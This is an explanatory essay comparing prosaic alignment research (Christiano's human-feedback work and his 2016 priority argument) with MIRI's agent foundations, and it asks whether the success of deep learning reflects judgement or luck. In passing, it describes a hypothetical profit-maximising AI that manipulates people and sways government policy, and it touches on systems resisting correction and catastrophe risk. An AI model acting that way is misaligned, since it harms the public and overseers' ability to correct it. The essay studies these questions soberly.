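# Luck and judgement in AI safety's bets on how advanced AI would be built

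## Two research programmes and one outcome

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people intend. Research on it began well before anyone knew how to build the systems it was mainly about, which would match human ability across most intellectual tasks (artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though definitions vary) or exceed it. Researchers in the 2010s therefore had to guess what such a system would look like. Some started from the machine learning of their day and asked how to align a much more powerful version of it. Others looked for a theory of intelligent agents that would hold for a machine of any design. Machine learning then produced the most capable systems, and the first group gained a reputation for foresight. Whether it deserves that reputation, and whether the second group deserves the opposite one, depends on how much of the result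 came from judgement and how much from luck.

### The alignment problem

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, gives a well-known illustration in *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. It uses a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water until the room floods. The broom did what Mickey asked, and the room flooded because of everything he had left out of the request.

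Real optimisation programs produce similar surprises. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an experiment in which Bird and Layzell (2002) used a genetic algorithm, a program that varies candidate designs and keeps the better ones, to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm produced a circuit that used the tracks of its own board as a makeshift radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers.

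That result harmed nobody, but alignment researchers worry about the same kind of mistake in a system more capable than the people who would have to correct it. Soares and Fallenstein divide the problem into three questions: how to make an agent (a system that acts in an environment) pursue the goals its designers give it, how to specify beneficial goals, and how to ensure that the agent cooperates when its programmers find a fault and want to change it.

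### Rival ways of building AI

The answers depend partly on what sort of machine one has in mind. A paradigm here is a general approach to building AI, defined by what people write by hand, what the machine learns, and what it learns from. Researchers were pursuing several in the 2000s and 2010s.

In hand-coded logic, engineers write down facts and rules in a formal language, and a program draws conclusions from them. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, spent decades collecting common-sense statements in this way. In probabilistic models, the designer states which quantities matter and how they depend on one another, for example that a disease causes certain symptoms, and the program computes how probable each explanation is given the evidence. Brain emulation would involve scanning a human brain in enough detail to simulate it on a computer, which would not require a theory of intelligence.

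Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. A network consists of simple arithmetic units, and adjustable numbers called parameters set how strongly each unit affects the next. During training, a procedure measures how far the network's output is from the desired one and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions the network can do the task, although nobody wrote down how. This makes alignment harder, because an engineer cannot tell what the network will do just by reading the program. It also makes scaling (improving a system mainly by adding computing power, data and parameters to a known method) attractive.

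A group that devotes its effort to one of these approaches makes a paradigm bet, meaning that the value of its work depends on which approach succeeds. For instance, a tool for finding contradictions in a database of hand-written rules is of little use for a neural network, which has no such rules.

### Learning a goal from human feedback

Paul Christiano, a researcher at UC Berkeley and then at OpenAI, used the term "prosaic AGI" for AGI that people might build without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment is research on aligning such AGI, using existing machine-learning methods as a model of future systems.

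One of its early problems concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but most tasks have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. It is unclear how to write a formula that uses the robot's sensor readings to measure how well an egg is scrambled, and a rough formula will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. People can, however, recognise a well-scrambled egg.

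The method exploits this. The system acts, and software selects pairs of short clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person watches both and picks the better one, or marks them as equal or impossible to compare. A second neural network, the reward model, estimates a reward for each moment in a clip. If the estimates add up to R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second, the model's predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

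$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Equal totals give 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Since people make mistakes even in easy cases, the researchers also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, which keeps the prediction from rising above 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. Meanwhile, the system practises earning the estimated reward, and its new behaviour supplies new clips for people to compare.

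Christiano and colleagues tried this on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors received a one- or two-sentence description of each task, typically took three to five seconds per comparison, and spent between half an hour and five hours on each task. The system learned most of the tasks with feedback on less than 1 per cent of its interactions with the environment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. In all these tasks, a person can see at a glance which clip is better. The experiments did not show what to do when a system's work is too complicated for people to judge.

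### Reasoning about a successor

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on the decisions, beliefs and goals of idealised agents, and on how they reason about themselves. MIRI is the organisation most closely associated with it. Soares and Fallenstein explain the aim by analogy with chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution to the game as a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer could complete that search, but programmers learned from the description what their practical shortcuts were approximating. MIRI wanted a comparable description for intelligence in general.

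If people build a fairly intelligent system and it designs a more intelligent one, the safety of the second depends on the reasoning of the first. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent could reason reliably about successors far more intelligent than itself. The agent cannot work out in advance what its successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be any smarter. It needs some more abstract kind of confidence in its successor.

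The article *Vingean reflection*, on the discussion site LessWrong, illustrates such confidence with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its makers could not predict its exact moves, but they understood how it searched through possible sequences of moves, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and going about it effectively.

Making this precise is hard. Take an agent that trusts only what it can prove in a formal logical system. It might try to argue that its successor reasons much as it does, that its own reasoning is sound, and that its successor's reasoning is therefore sound. The second step fails. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent formal system strong enough to express arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent cannot prove that a successor using the same system is reliable, even if it is. MIRI's researchers call this the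 Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. Soares and Fallenstein accept that practical machines will use probabilities rather than proofs, but they argue that many of the same obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. By 2014 they had partial solutions in simplified models but no general solution.

The statement of the successor problem does not mention neural networks, training data or any other feature of a particular technology. The human-feedback experiment used neural networks both for the system that acted and for the model of what people wanted. If brain emulation had arrived first, much of the 2017 engineering would have lost its purpose, but the statement of the successor problem would not have changed. Christiano's programme therefore had more to lose than the other programme from a wrong guess about the paradigm, and more to gain from a right one.

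### From 2014 to 2026

The two programmes were never entirely separate camps. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, notes in his retrospective *What just happened?* (2026) that Christiano wrote several agent foundations papers himself, and MIRI for its part took up machine learning as well. The main dates are these:

- December 2014: MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announces Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, at first under the title "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests".
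- June 2016: Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, list five practical research problems about accidents in machine-learning systems. Christiano is a co-author.
- July 2016: MIRI explains that its agenda will carry the new title "Agent Foundations", to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning, that it means to pursue in parallel. Taylor (2016) sets out eight research areas for aligning advanced machine-learning systems.
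- November 2016: Christiano publishes an essay arguing that alignment researchers should give prosaic AGI more attention than any other case.
- June 2017: Christiano and colleagues release the human-feedback paper.
- 2018 to 2020: OpenAI trains GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, each far larger than the one before. These are large language models, neural networks that learn by predicting the next piece of a text.
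- 2022: OpenAI uses human feedback to train InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions, and then releases ChatGPT to the public.

In late 2026 the most capable systems still belong to this line. They are large neural networks that developers first train to predict text and then train a great deal further. People disagree about whether any of them is AGI and how many new ideas it took to get this far.

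### From a correct assumption to good judgement

One group's assumption about AI appears to have come closer to what happened than the alternatives did. Ngo writes that the prosaic AGI intuition "has been vindicated", arguing that the field is now much closer to AGI and has learned nothing fundamentally new about intelligence along the way. Some of Christiano's opponents have made a smaller concession. In a discussion with Ngo in late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, allowed that GPT-3 was "some evidence" for the viewpoint of Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's work on the model. Yudkowsky considered that viewpoint close to Christiano's, and gave it credit because Amodei had made something like a prediction in advance.

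According to Ngo, people took Christiano's correct predictions, together with his general thoughtfulness, as evidence for OpenAI's research directions and overall strategy. Ngo considers this a mistake. He thinks Christiano was right about how AI would develop but still failed to find a defensible research strategy. This is one person's assessment, and a severe one, but it usefully separates the forecast from the plan that went with it.

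A more basic difficulty is that a forecast can come true without having been well judged. Duke's *Thinking in Bets* (2018) points out that no sober person regards getting home safely after driving drunk as proof of a good decision or of good driving. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a drunk driver crashes on one trip in 1,000 and a sober driver on one in 10,000. The drunk driver runs ten times the risk but still gets home 999 times out of 1,000, so a safe arrival is almost no evidence of whether a driver had been drinking. Nor does a careful driver's ending up in hospital show bad driving if another car ran a red light, and a defender of agent foundations could reasonably make the same argument about that programme.

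A good outcome doesn't prove that the decision behind it was good, which is obvious for drunk driving but much easier to miss elsewhere. Baron and Hershey found in 1988 that people rate the same decision as better when they learn it turned out well, and *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a preregistered replication, supports the finding. In *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column for statisticians in Amstat News, Mark Otto calls a bad decision with a good outcome "dumb luck" and considers it the most damaging combination, because success teaches people to repeat the bad decision. In AI safety, a funder or a government might defer on the next hard question to whoever was right about the last one, but that deference has no basis if luck explains the earlier success.

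The comparison with the driver has limits, however. Accident statistics from many other trips show that drunk driving is reckless, whatever happened on this one. No such statistics exist on how often AI arrives through deep learning, because there is only one history to observe. A correct forecast can also be more informative than a safe arrival. Nearly every driver gets home, but when a forecaster is right and most informed people are wrong, that success needs explaining. How much credit Christiano's assumption earns therefore depends on exactly what he claimed in 2016 and how confidently.

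## What the prosaic bet claimed

In a November 2016 essay, Christiano wrote that there was "a reasonable chance (>10%)" that people would build prosaic AGI, which is a weaker claim than his later reputation suggests. He gave no upper figure, so his own estimate could have been 15 per cent or 60 per cent, but he never claimed that prosaic AGI was more likely than not. He still concluded that it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, and most of his argument is about why a modest probability supports such a strong conclusion.

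### From a possibility to a priority

Christiano started from the possibility that a large neural network might reproduce the fast part of human thought, and that engineers might reach human-level intelligence by attaching simple mechanisms such as memory and attention. He expected most of the training to use reinforcement learning. He also expected people to learn a lot along the way, including which designs work and how to tune them.

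Christiano argued that nobody would know how to align such a machine, because reinforcement learning needs a reward and nobody had a formula for what humans want. His example was a company run by software to maximize profit. If the software were powerful, the company might sell cheaper widgets, but it might also manipulate people or influence government policy. Its shareholders would benefit only while they controlled its hardware or its reward signal. Developers could agree to handicap their systems for safety, but anyone who handicapped theirs less would gain an economic advantage, and a few defectors might overtake a cautious majority. Christiano thought humanity would probably cope, but he found the chance of a very bad outcome unreasonably high.

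Christiano doubted that alignment methods would appear as the systems improved. A programmer in 2016 could already write code that might, with enough computing power and adjustment, produce a superhuman reinforcement learner, but nobody could write code for any of the existing alignment proposals. Prosaic AGI would by definition arrive without a great discovery about intelligence, so there was no particular reason to expect a discovery that would solve this problem. He allowed that having the system to work with might make researchers several times more efficient, but they still would not know how to begin.

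Christiano based the probability mainly on the record of learning algorithms over the previous 30 years and on the lack of convincing arguments against prosaic AGI. He also guessed that someone in 1990 who had to write down a concrete way AGI might work could easily have put 10 to 20 per cent on the same family of designs, and 20 to 40 per cent if the question was what prosaic AGI would look like. He cited no forecasts from 1990, and his guess, made in 2016, may owe a good deal to hindsight. If the guess is right, though, researchers can make useful predictions about a design decades in advance.

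Christiano thought that AGI was much more likely to be prosaic if it came soon, which makes sense, since a short interval leaves little time for new ideas. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps 10 times more important if AI arrives within 15 years than if it arrives later. If AI comes late, many more people will have worked on the problem by then, so each extra hour will add less. Suppose, for example, that the value of an extra hour is inversely proportional to the total work done before AGI. If the field does 1,000 person-years of work in the early case and 10,000 in the late one, an hour is worth 10 times as much in the early case.

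### The cost of not knowing the details

Some people thought that nobody could do meaningful alignment work without knowing more about what powerful AI would look like. Christiano answered that existing alignment proposals depended only weakly on most of the missing details, such as the network's architecture or the procedure that adjusts its parameters. Ngo's *What just happened?* compares the original objection with the arguments OpenAI researchers later gave for building larger language models.

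He also put a limit on the damage in the worst case, where each possible value of some unknown detail would call for a completely different approach to alignment. Knowing the right value in advance would then speed up the work by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{p_{\max}}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the likeliest possibility. Suppose there are four possible architectures, with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and work on one is worthless for the others. A researcher who picks the likeliest has a 40 per cent chance of doing useful work. With advance knowledge the chance would be 100 per cent, or 2.5 times as high. Christiano thought the details most likely to be critical were large-scale architectural decisions, where the possibilities were relatively few.

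A reader objected that the formula should use the least likely possibility. If a field divides its effort in proportion to the probabilities, and an architecture with a 10 per cent probability is the one that gets built, only a tenth of the work was useful. Knowing the architecture in advance would have made the field's effort 10 times as useful. Christiano replied that he was thinking of the expected impact of the first unit of effort, which goes to the most likely possibility. He accepted that the actual impact might be radically lower for someone unlucky.

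Both calculations are correct, but the factor of 2.5 measures the average loss from ignorance ex ante (judged by what people know when they choose), while the factor of 10 measures the loss ex post (once the result is known) when the result is unlucky. The researcher who picked the 40 per cent architecture made the choice most likely to be useful, yet six times in ten the work would still turn out not to be.

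This limit is reassuring only if one paradigm is fairly likely. If the most likely paradigm had only a 10 per cent chance of being right, and work on it didn't help with the others, knowing the paradigm in advance could make the work 10 times as useful, even on average. Christiano therefore needed another reason to think the work would be useful outside the case it was designed for.

### Lessons for other kinds of AI

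His reason was that whatever AGI people built would probably use many of the same techniques as prosaic AGI. Where those techniques made alignment difficult, researchers would have to deal with the difficulty one way or another. He also thought a concrete model was among the best aids to progress, even for someone sure that at least one qualitative change in AI was still to come.

How much a safety method would carry over to another kind of AI depends on the method and the system. Human feedback, for example, could help train many kinds of system that learn from a reward, but it would do little for a program that draws conclusions from hand-written rules.

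The disagreement continued after neural networks became much more capable. According to one reader's summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Yudkowsky thinks current approaches to machine learning won't scale to AGI, so alignment techniques designed for them won't help with whatever does. Quintin Pope, who wrote the objections, replies that improvements in machine learning have usually combined well with earlier alignment methods and will probably continue to. His evidence is relevant to the next generation of neural networks but much weaker for some other kind of machine, because none of the improvements he has in mind involved such a change.

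*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* questions even the step from current neural networks to future ones. It argues that studies of present systems and the older theoretical case for pessimism about AGI are about different things, so encouraging results from the studies need not weaken the pessimism. This conceptual argument threatens some prosaic research more than the rest. Anyone who infers that AGI will behave well because current models do is relying on the connection the paper denies. Christiano, by contrast, wanted in 2016 to find an approach that would work whatever the unknown details turned out to be, and he did not take the good behaviour of existing systems as a premise.

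### Prediction, priority and strategy

The bet combined three claims that people can accept or reject separately. The prediction is that AGI will be prosaic, and Christiano put the probability of this at more than 10 per cent. The priority claim is that prosaic AGI deserves more research than any other case, even if it is not the most likely. The research strategy is to develop alignment methods using existing machine learning as the model, expecting that these methods will help.

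The success of deep learning most directly supports the prediction. AGI could consist of neural networks that human feedback fails to align. The prediction would then be true, and the priority claim might be too, since the problem would be real and urgent, but the strategy would fail.

Ngo argues that even a correct prediction does not settle which strategy to choose. He thinks both Christiano and MIRI treated an understanding of intelligence as useful mainly for building an aligned AGI from scratch. Such an understanding could also help researchers align an AGI that developers had built without it, and Ngo favours agent foundations for this purpose. He suggests that Christiano overlooked this use because he thought of building and aligning as consecutive steps, whereas developers would apply alignment techniques throughout the building process.

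If Ngo is right, the arrival of neural networks did not by itself make agent foundations the wrong research. His criticism of Christiano may be a little strong, though. Christiano's 2016 argument was for working on prosaic AGI, and a theorist could do that with mathematics. Christiano also supported theoretical work on how a system can learn rules of reasoning that remain reliable on questions whose answers nobody can quickly check.

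The name "prosaic alignment" is part of the trouble, because it can be read in two ways. Ngo points out that Christiano seems to have meant "[prosaic AI] alignment", the alignment of a certain kind of AI, but that readers can just as easily take it as "prosaic [AI alignment]", an unadventurous way of doing alignment. The second meaning has caught on. *My research agenda and work*, for instance, divides most of the field into theory about idealised agents and "empirical study of current systems", and calls the latter prosaic alignment. Because the name now refers to both a forecast and a method, people can easily mistake the forecast's success for the method's.

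### When a 10 per cent chance is enough

The priority claim is easier to examine with numbers. The following example is an illustration and not a calculation that Christiano published. Suppose that prosaic AGI has a 10 per cent chance and other AGI a 90 per cent chance, that prosaic AGI always comes early and other AGI always comes late, and that an hour of work is equally productive on either. Using Christiano's factor of 10 for early arrival, the expected value of an hour is

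$$0.10 \times 10 = 1.0 \quad \text{for prosaic AGI}, \qquad 0.90 \times 1 = 0.9 \quad \text{for other AGI.}$$

Prosaic AGI comes out narrowly ahead, although it is nine times less likely. Most changes to the assumptions either reverse this result or make it much stronger.

| Change to the example | Value of work on prosaic AGI | Value of work on other AGI |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.0 | 0.9 |
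| Early work is 8 times as important, not 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Prosaic AGI has a 5% chance | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Prosaic AGI has a 30% chance | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Half of the prosaic cases come late | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| One in 20 of the other cases comes early | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Work on prosaic AGI is half as productive | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Other AGI is three equally likely kinds, each needing separate research | 1.0 | 0.3 for each kind |

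If the chance of prosaic AGI is 10 per cent, it comes out ahead only if early work is more than 9 times as important as late work. If early work is exactly 10 times as important, the chance has to exceed one in 11, or about 9.1 per cent. Christiano described the factor of 10 as a guess from simple heuristics, which is too rough to rule out 8.

The timing assumption is the least realistic. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano*, some years after the essay, Christiano put the chance of advanced AI at 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. The 15-year window of 2016 ran to 2031, so he apparently still thought that AI would probably arrive after it. If a large share of prosaic AGI comes late, a 10 per cent chance of prosaic AGI isn't enough to support the priority claim. A 30 per cent chance can be enough. If half of the prosaic cases and a tenth of the others come early, the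 values are about 1.65 and 1.33. The priority claim is therefore much more secure if Christiano's ">10%" meant something like 30 per cent than if it meant 11.

The comparison also depends on how well each kind of work transfers to other kinds of AGI. Suppose work on prosaic AGI keeps half its usefulness when AGI turns out to be of another kind. Its value in the original example then rises from 1.0 to 1.45. But agent foundations was supposed to apply to machines of any design. If it did, and were equally productive, its value would be 0.9 from the other cases plus 1.0 from the prosaic case, or 1.9 in total. No probability of prosaic AGI would reverse that ranking. The prosaic programme is preferable only if the general theory would be harder to produce or less useful for understanding the neural networks engineers work with. Christiano's estimate of how likely prosaic AGI is can't settle either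 point.

The size of the margin also affects how a whole field should divide its people. If returns diminish so that each doubling of effort on a problem brings the same gain, the best split is proportional to the two values. In the original example, about 53 per cent of the effort would go to prosaic AGI and 47 per cent to the rest. That would make prosaic AGI the largest focus, as Christiano wanted, without giving anyone a reason to abandon the alternatives.

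The priority claim could therefore have been sound even if deep learning had stalled. If progress had stopped in 2018 and AGI had come decades later by some other route, much of the work on prosaic alignment would have lost its value. But the original example already assumes that prosaic AGI fails to appear nine times in ten, and the case for the work rests on its importance in the remaining case. A stall would have counted against a claim that AGI was bound to be prosaic, but Christiano had not made that claim.

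The success of deep learning also does not show that the priority claim was sound. With a 10 per cent chance of prosaic AGI, and early work only 3 times as important as late work, research on prosaic AGI would have had a value of 0.3, against 0.9 for the rest. Giving it priority would have been a mistake on what was known at the time, even though the later success of neural networks would have made it look like good judgement.

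### The objection that prosaic AGI can't be aligned

The example also assumes that alignment work is equally productive for every kind of AI, which some researchers, especially at MIRI, rejected. According to Christiano, they thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that the most likely way to build an aligned AI was to understand intelligence much better. They believed that people would be in deep trouble if they built AGI before they had that understanding.

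MIRI's researchers worried that machine learning can hide a problem without solving it. For example, engineers might train a neural network to predict which mathematical statements are true among those nobody has yet proved or refuted, and it might do well. The network would then contain some method for reasoning about such statements, but the engineers would be no closer to knowing what it was. The researchers doubted that anyone would have good grounds for calling an AI aligned without understanding it in the way Deep Blue's makers understood their program.

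Christiano replied that nobody had grounds to be confident of this. Showing that a problem has no solution requires ruling out every possible solution, including those no one has thought of. He compared this with the difficulty of showing that nobody can break into a computer system. He thought the existing arguments for infeasibility were nowhere near rigorous enough. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he says a related reason for optimism is that many algorithmic problems are either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible.

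The reply works well against a claim that the problem is impossible in principle, but much less well against a claim that researchers won't finish in time. Suppose an alignment method needs 25 years of work in which each step depends on the one before. The problem has a solution, but no number of researchers will find it in 15 years. MIRI could argue that prosaic alignment is like this by estimating how long the research takes. The estimate could be wrong, but MIRI would not have to prove that every possible method fails.

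Deadlines are a particular problem for the priority claim, because if advanced AI arrives early, each hour of work matters more but there is less time to finish anything. Christiano's factor of 10 assumes that returns diminish from the start. If an alignment method is useless until it is finished, the first hours of work may be worth very little when AI arrives early. The comparison with computer security also burdens his own side, since anyone who calls a powerful system safely aligned has to rule out every way it might go wrong.

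Some of the disagreement came from different standards of success, so the same method could fail MIRI's standard and meet Christiano's. According to AI Impacts, MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody would ever create unaligned intelligences, whereas Christiano wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences at least as well placed as humans were when building them.

The numbers in the example show how much doubt is compatible with the priority claim. The calculation here assumes, generously to MIRI, that other kinds of AGI are certainly alignable. At a 10 per cent chance of prosaic AGI, the claim holds only if prosaic alignment is more than 90 per cent likely to be feasible. At a 30 per cent chance, the threshold falls to about 23 per cent, so a person could reasonably accept the claim if they gave feasibility a 50 per cent chance, but not if they gave it 10 per cent.

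Christiano's other reply was that work on prosaic alignment could be valuable even if it never produced a method, because it would be extremely important to know if aligning prosaic AGI was infeasible. In that case, researchers would be unable to catch up on alignment after somebody built prosaic AGI, and humanity would have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe. Very strong evidence of infeasibility could change researchers' priorities, and he thought AI researchers probably couldn't be persuaded to take a different approach to development without it.

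This depends on how the work fails. Ten years without a solution might mean that no solution exists, that too few people were looking, or that they looked in the wrong places. A sceptical engineer would want stronger evidence, such as an argument that a whole class of methods must fail for the same reason. Christiano's approach suited that aim because he alternated between proposing methods and searching for fundamental obstacles to them, though he had no guarantee of finding either a working method or such an obstacle.

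MIRI eventually moved towards coordination without waiting for such a result. In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Herd writes as an outside observer that MIRI considers an AI catastrophe about 99 per cent likely and therefore wants to stop AGI research entirely. He says MIRI expects this to fail but sees it as the least hopeless option. If he is right, MIRI agreed with Christiano about what infeasibility would imply, but did not think it needed the strong evidence that Christiano thought necessary to persuade others.

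People who thought prosaic alignment infeasible could draw conclusions other than the need for coordination. As Ngo understands it, MIRI used the same premise to justify trying to build its own AGI, based on agent foundations. That plan would make sense only if such an AGI were easier to align than a prosaic one and could be built first.

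## What agent foundations assumed about future AI

People often describe agent foundations as a bet on a different paradigm, which MIRI lost when deep learning succeeded. A plan to build an AGI from a new theory of intelligence does sound like such a bet, but the description can mean at least three things, each with different conditions for losing.

| What MIRI's researchers might have been betting on | What would count as losing |
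|---|---|
| A forecast: neural networks will not lead to AGI | Neural networks lead to AGI |
| A general theory: results about agents will hold for a machine of any design | Nobody finds the theory, or it tells engineers little about the machines they build |
| A steering plan: a better theory will let people build AGI in a way that is easier to align | Developers reach AGI with a design that is hard to align before the alternative is ready |

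The success of deep learning counts most directly against the forecast. It also makes the steering plan less likely to succeed, but it doesn't refute the plan's reasoning, which depends on which designs people can align. The general theory could succeed or fail regardless of what engineers built.

### Yudkowsky on neural networks

The main evidence for the forecast comes from Yudkowsky, particularly his 17 November 2008 essay "Logical or Connectionist AI?". Connectionist AI means neural networks. According to the summary in MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, people present logical and connectionist AI as a grand dichotomy when they are only two of many possible designs.

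Yudkowsky objected to a popular argument that researchers should switch to neural networks because hand-written logic had failed to produce intelligence. He replied that the failure of one approach is very weak evidence about whether another will work. Neural networks had by then gone 30 years without producing real AI, and he said that this alone supported no conclusion either. He was much more definite about hand-written logic, which he believed would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon.

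The essay also praises a neural network. Yudkowsky had seen a robot learn to run in about a minute, using a network of about 20 neurons, each with its own equation. Its builders had designed the network from a detailed study of biology and knew how it worked. Nobody knows what most of a large language model's billions of parameters do, so his admiration for the robot is poor evidence that he expected anything like today's systems.

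In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky called himself "no fan of neurons". In other writing from this period, he asked why a network should become intelligent just because it was parallel and interconnected like a brain. He thought the usual artificial networks resembled a brain only on the surface, and that the brain's abilities might have more to do with natural selection than with neurons.

Readers have since argued about how much to infer from this. One defender pointed out that Yudkowsky was attacking a bad argument for neural networks, which is different from predicting that they would fail. A critic replied that somebody who expected neural networks to succeed might have written any one of these passages, but is unlikely to have written them all. The critic's argument is more convincing, although Yudkowsky never gave a probability or a date that anyone could score.

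The defender also suggested that Yudkowsky might have kept quiet about the promise of neural networks if he had seen it, because he thought them dangerous. The critic replied that Yudkowsky could then have said nothing about them, and could also have published a cryptographic hash of his prediction, a short code that hides the prediction but lets the writer prove later what it was. The defender eventually accepted that the record is evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement of which approaches would work, but not against his judgement of which ones people could align.

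The evidence after 2008 is weaker. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an appeal for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic claimed, from memory of a Facebook discussion, that Yudkowsky still favoured symbolic AI (roughly, hand-written logic) in about 2015 or 2016. Another commenter objected that this contradicted what Yudkowsky had written in 2008. In January 2026 the critic reread the Facebook comments, reported having misremembered important details, and asked readers to treat the account as "unreliable memory", so it provides almost no evidence of Yudkowsky's views in those years.

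There is also a story that Yudkowsky was surprised in March 2016 when AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that used neural networks, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The story is plausible but only hearsay, told by someone who heard it from a person who once worked at MIRI.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who has written about scaling, argued in 2023 that Yudkowsky was wrong about timing. In Gwern's account, Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks could work, but mainly objected that nobody could see inside them well enough to trust them with great power. Gwern thinks this is still true. Almost everyone on LessWrong who looked at neural networks in 2008, Gwern included, thought they were a very long way from AGI, because even their most enthusiastic promoters could point to little more impressive than prizes for recognising handwritten digits. Gwern makes an exception for Shane Legg, who later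 co-founded DeepMind, but believes Legg was right partly because he was excited about neuroscience, which turned out to have little to do with the result.

This account is fair to Yudkowsky's worry about safety but generous about his views on what neural networks could do. He asked why a network should become intelligent at all, which expresses doubt about more than the date. Timing also matters to a research organisation. MIRI might have had time to develop its theory and then a safer kind of machine if neural networks had been 50 years from AGI, but probably not if they were 15 years away.

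### A lost bet or a long shot

In an online exchange in the early 2020s, a critic wrote that MIRI had "bet heavily" against deep learning and lost just as heavily. Someone replying from MIRI's side agreed and said this was true in two ways.

One was Yudkowsky's forecast. According to the reply, he had not predicted, before deep learning took off, that neural networks would be a big deal. He had expected some other approach, neither neural networks nor old-fashioned symbolic AI, to reach milestones such as mastering Go. This account was written after the fact, but it comes from a colleague who had no reason to invent a mistake, so it is the best evidence of what Yudkowsky expected in the years after 2008.

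The other was research into approaches to AI that people could align, because MIRI thought they could not align deep learning. According to the reply, MIRI expected this research to fail but thought the possible benefit justified the attempt. On this account, MIRI's attempt at the steering plan did not depend on believing that neural networks would stall.

If that is right, we can learn little about MIRI's judgement from the failure of the research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that MIRI gave the research a 5 per cent chance of success and a better-informed observer would have given it 1 per cent. Failure was then 95 per cent likely by MIRI's estimate and 99 per cent likely by the observer's, so it is only weak evidence that the observer's estimate was better. But the reply dates from after the failure, and people whose project has failed have a reason to remember expecting little. A written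 estimate from before the work began would be far more convincing.

The belief behind the plan is better documented. In a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky wrote that neural networks are opaque and hard to make transparent, and that their developers had not been thinking about long-term safety. He described a nightmare in which the world has mature, powerful and public techniques that combine to produce dangerous AI, and nobody can use them to build a safe one without redoing 30 years of work. The worry makes little sense unless techniques of this kind might become powerful. So in the same year that he was mocking the enthusiasm for neural networks, he was also concerned about what would happen if methods like them succeeded.

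MIRI's side also said in its reply that MIRI's defeat would have been more serious if deep networks had turned out to be much easier to align than it had thought. Its researchers were as pessimistic about this as ever. The critic argued that a network's behaviour depends more on its data and surroundings than on its architecture, so developers could align networks by testing them in simulations and trying to copy the brain circuits that produce human empathy. The aim would be an AI about as well aligned as a human being.

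MIRI's side answered that such an AI would remove almost all of the danger, and that computer scientists could probably align deep networks given enough time. It expected them to have some years before AGI and at most a few years after AGI before somebody caused a disaster. The two sides disagreed mainly about how long the work would take. Large language models don't settle this, although their arrival has shortened the time available.

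A MIRI employee went further in the fundraiser discussion, writing that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning was "never a crux" for Yudkowsky. Speaking personally, the employee said that Yudkowsky had always regarded his views on architecture as guesses. The employee argued that just as a spectator can't predict a strong chess program's moves but can be confident that it will win, we can be confident that any system powerful enough to do what people want from superhuman AI will be very hard to make safe, whatever its design.

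Critics in the discussion replied that this conclusion must depend on how the machine works. One quoted Clara Collier's review in Asterisk Magazine, which argued that systems trained on human writing may absorb human values and ways of thinking, and that MIRI's conclusions had not changed even though the technology had. The employee answered that MIRI had addressed this point in the material accompanying its 2025 book, and that the opacity of deep learning makes the problem worse.

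The employee did allow one exception, that architecture might matter if some particular design made reliable alignment possible. The whole steering plan falls under that exception. MIRI could believe that AGI was dangerous without any view about neural networks, but it could not choose a safer design to work towards without comparing the alternatives. Yudkowsky's guesses about architecture may therefore have affected what MIRI worked on, even if they had no bearing on how worried he was.

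### A theory for a machine of any design

The evidence for the general theory comes from MIRI's research itself. For example, the successor problem in the 2014 agenda applies to any agent that designs a more capable one. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* describes the organisation's main work from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research to make it possible to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophic outcomes. This description fits the general theory and the steering plan equally well, and by 2025 few people would have wanted to describe their past work as a bet against neural networks.

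The machine-learning agenda that MIRI announced in July 2016 is stronger evidence. MIRI would have had little reason to write one if it had been sure that neural networks would not lead to advanced AI. But the announcement came four months after AlphaGo's victory, so although it shows that MIRI was willing to consider neural networks in 2016, it doesn't show what its researchers had believed two years earlier.

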